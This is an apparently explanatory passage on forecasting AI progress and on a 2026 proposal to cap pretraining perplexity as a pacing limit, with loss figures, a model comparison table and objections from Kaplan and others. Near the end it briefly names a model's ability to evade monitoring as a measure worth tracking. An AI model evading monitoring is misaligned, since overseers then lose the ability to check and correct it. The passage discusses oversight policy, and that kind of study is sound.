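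These trends have already sped up once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on Epoch's index of AI capabilities became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress. Because the records cover only a few years, Farmer and Lafond's formula also implies that error in the estimated growth rate soon becomes the main source of forecast error.

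### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by **perplexity**, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

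loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-3.5's perplexity was therefore about 2.7, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's was about 2.1. The loss falls smoothly, but a forecaster can't tell from it alone which abilities will appear at a given loss. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

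Pachocki also wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

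| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Reasoning at length also improves a model's answers without lowering its perplexity.

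Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company also uses its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They also note, as Pachocki himself acknowledges, that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the curve must flatten above zero.

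Kaplan's last objection is that companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). The Lucas critique applies again here, because the historical link between perplexity and ability comes from years when companies were free to improve both stages of training, and a limit on one would change their behaviour.

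In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best such models did overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the figure would hold under a limit, because companies would then have more reason to improve everything else.

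When heat limited clock speed, chip designers turned to parallel hardware. A limit on perplexity would likewise hold back one source of ability and leave companies free to work on others. Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would do some good, especially alongside other measures. Anthropic proposes tracking measures closer to the outcomes that worry people: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.
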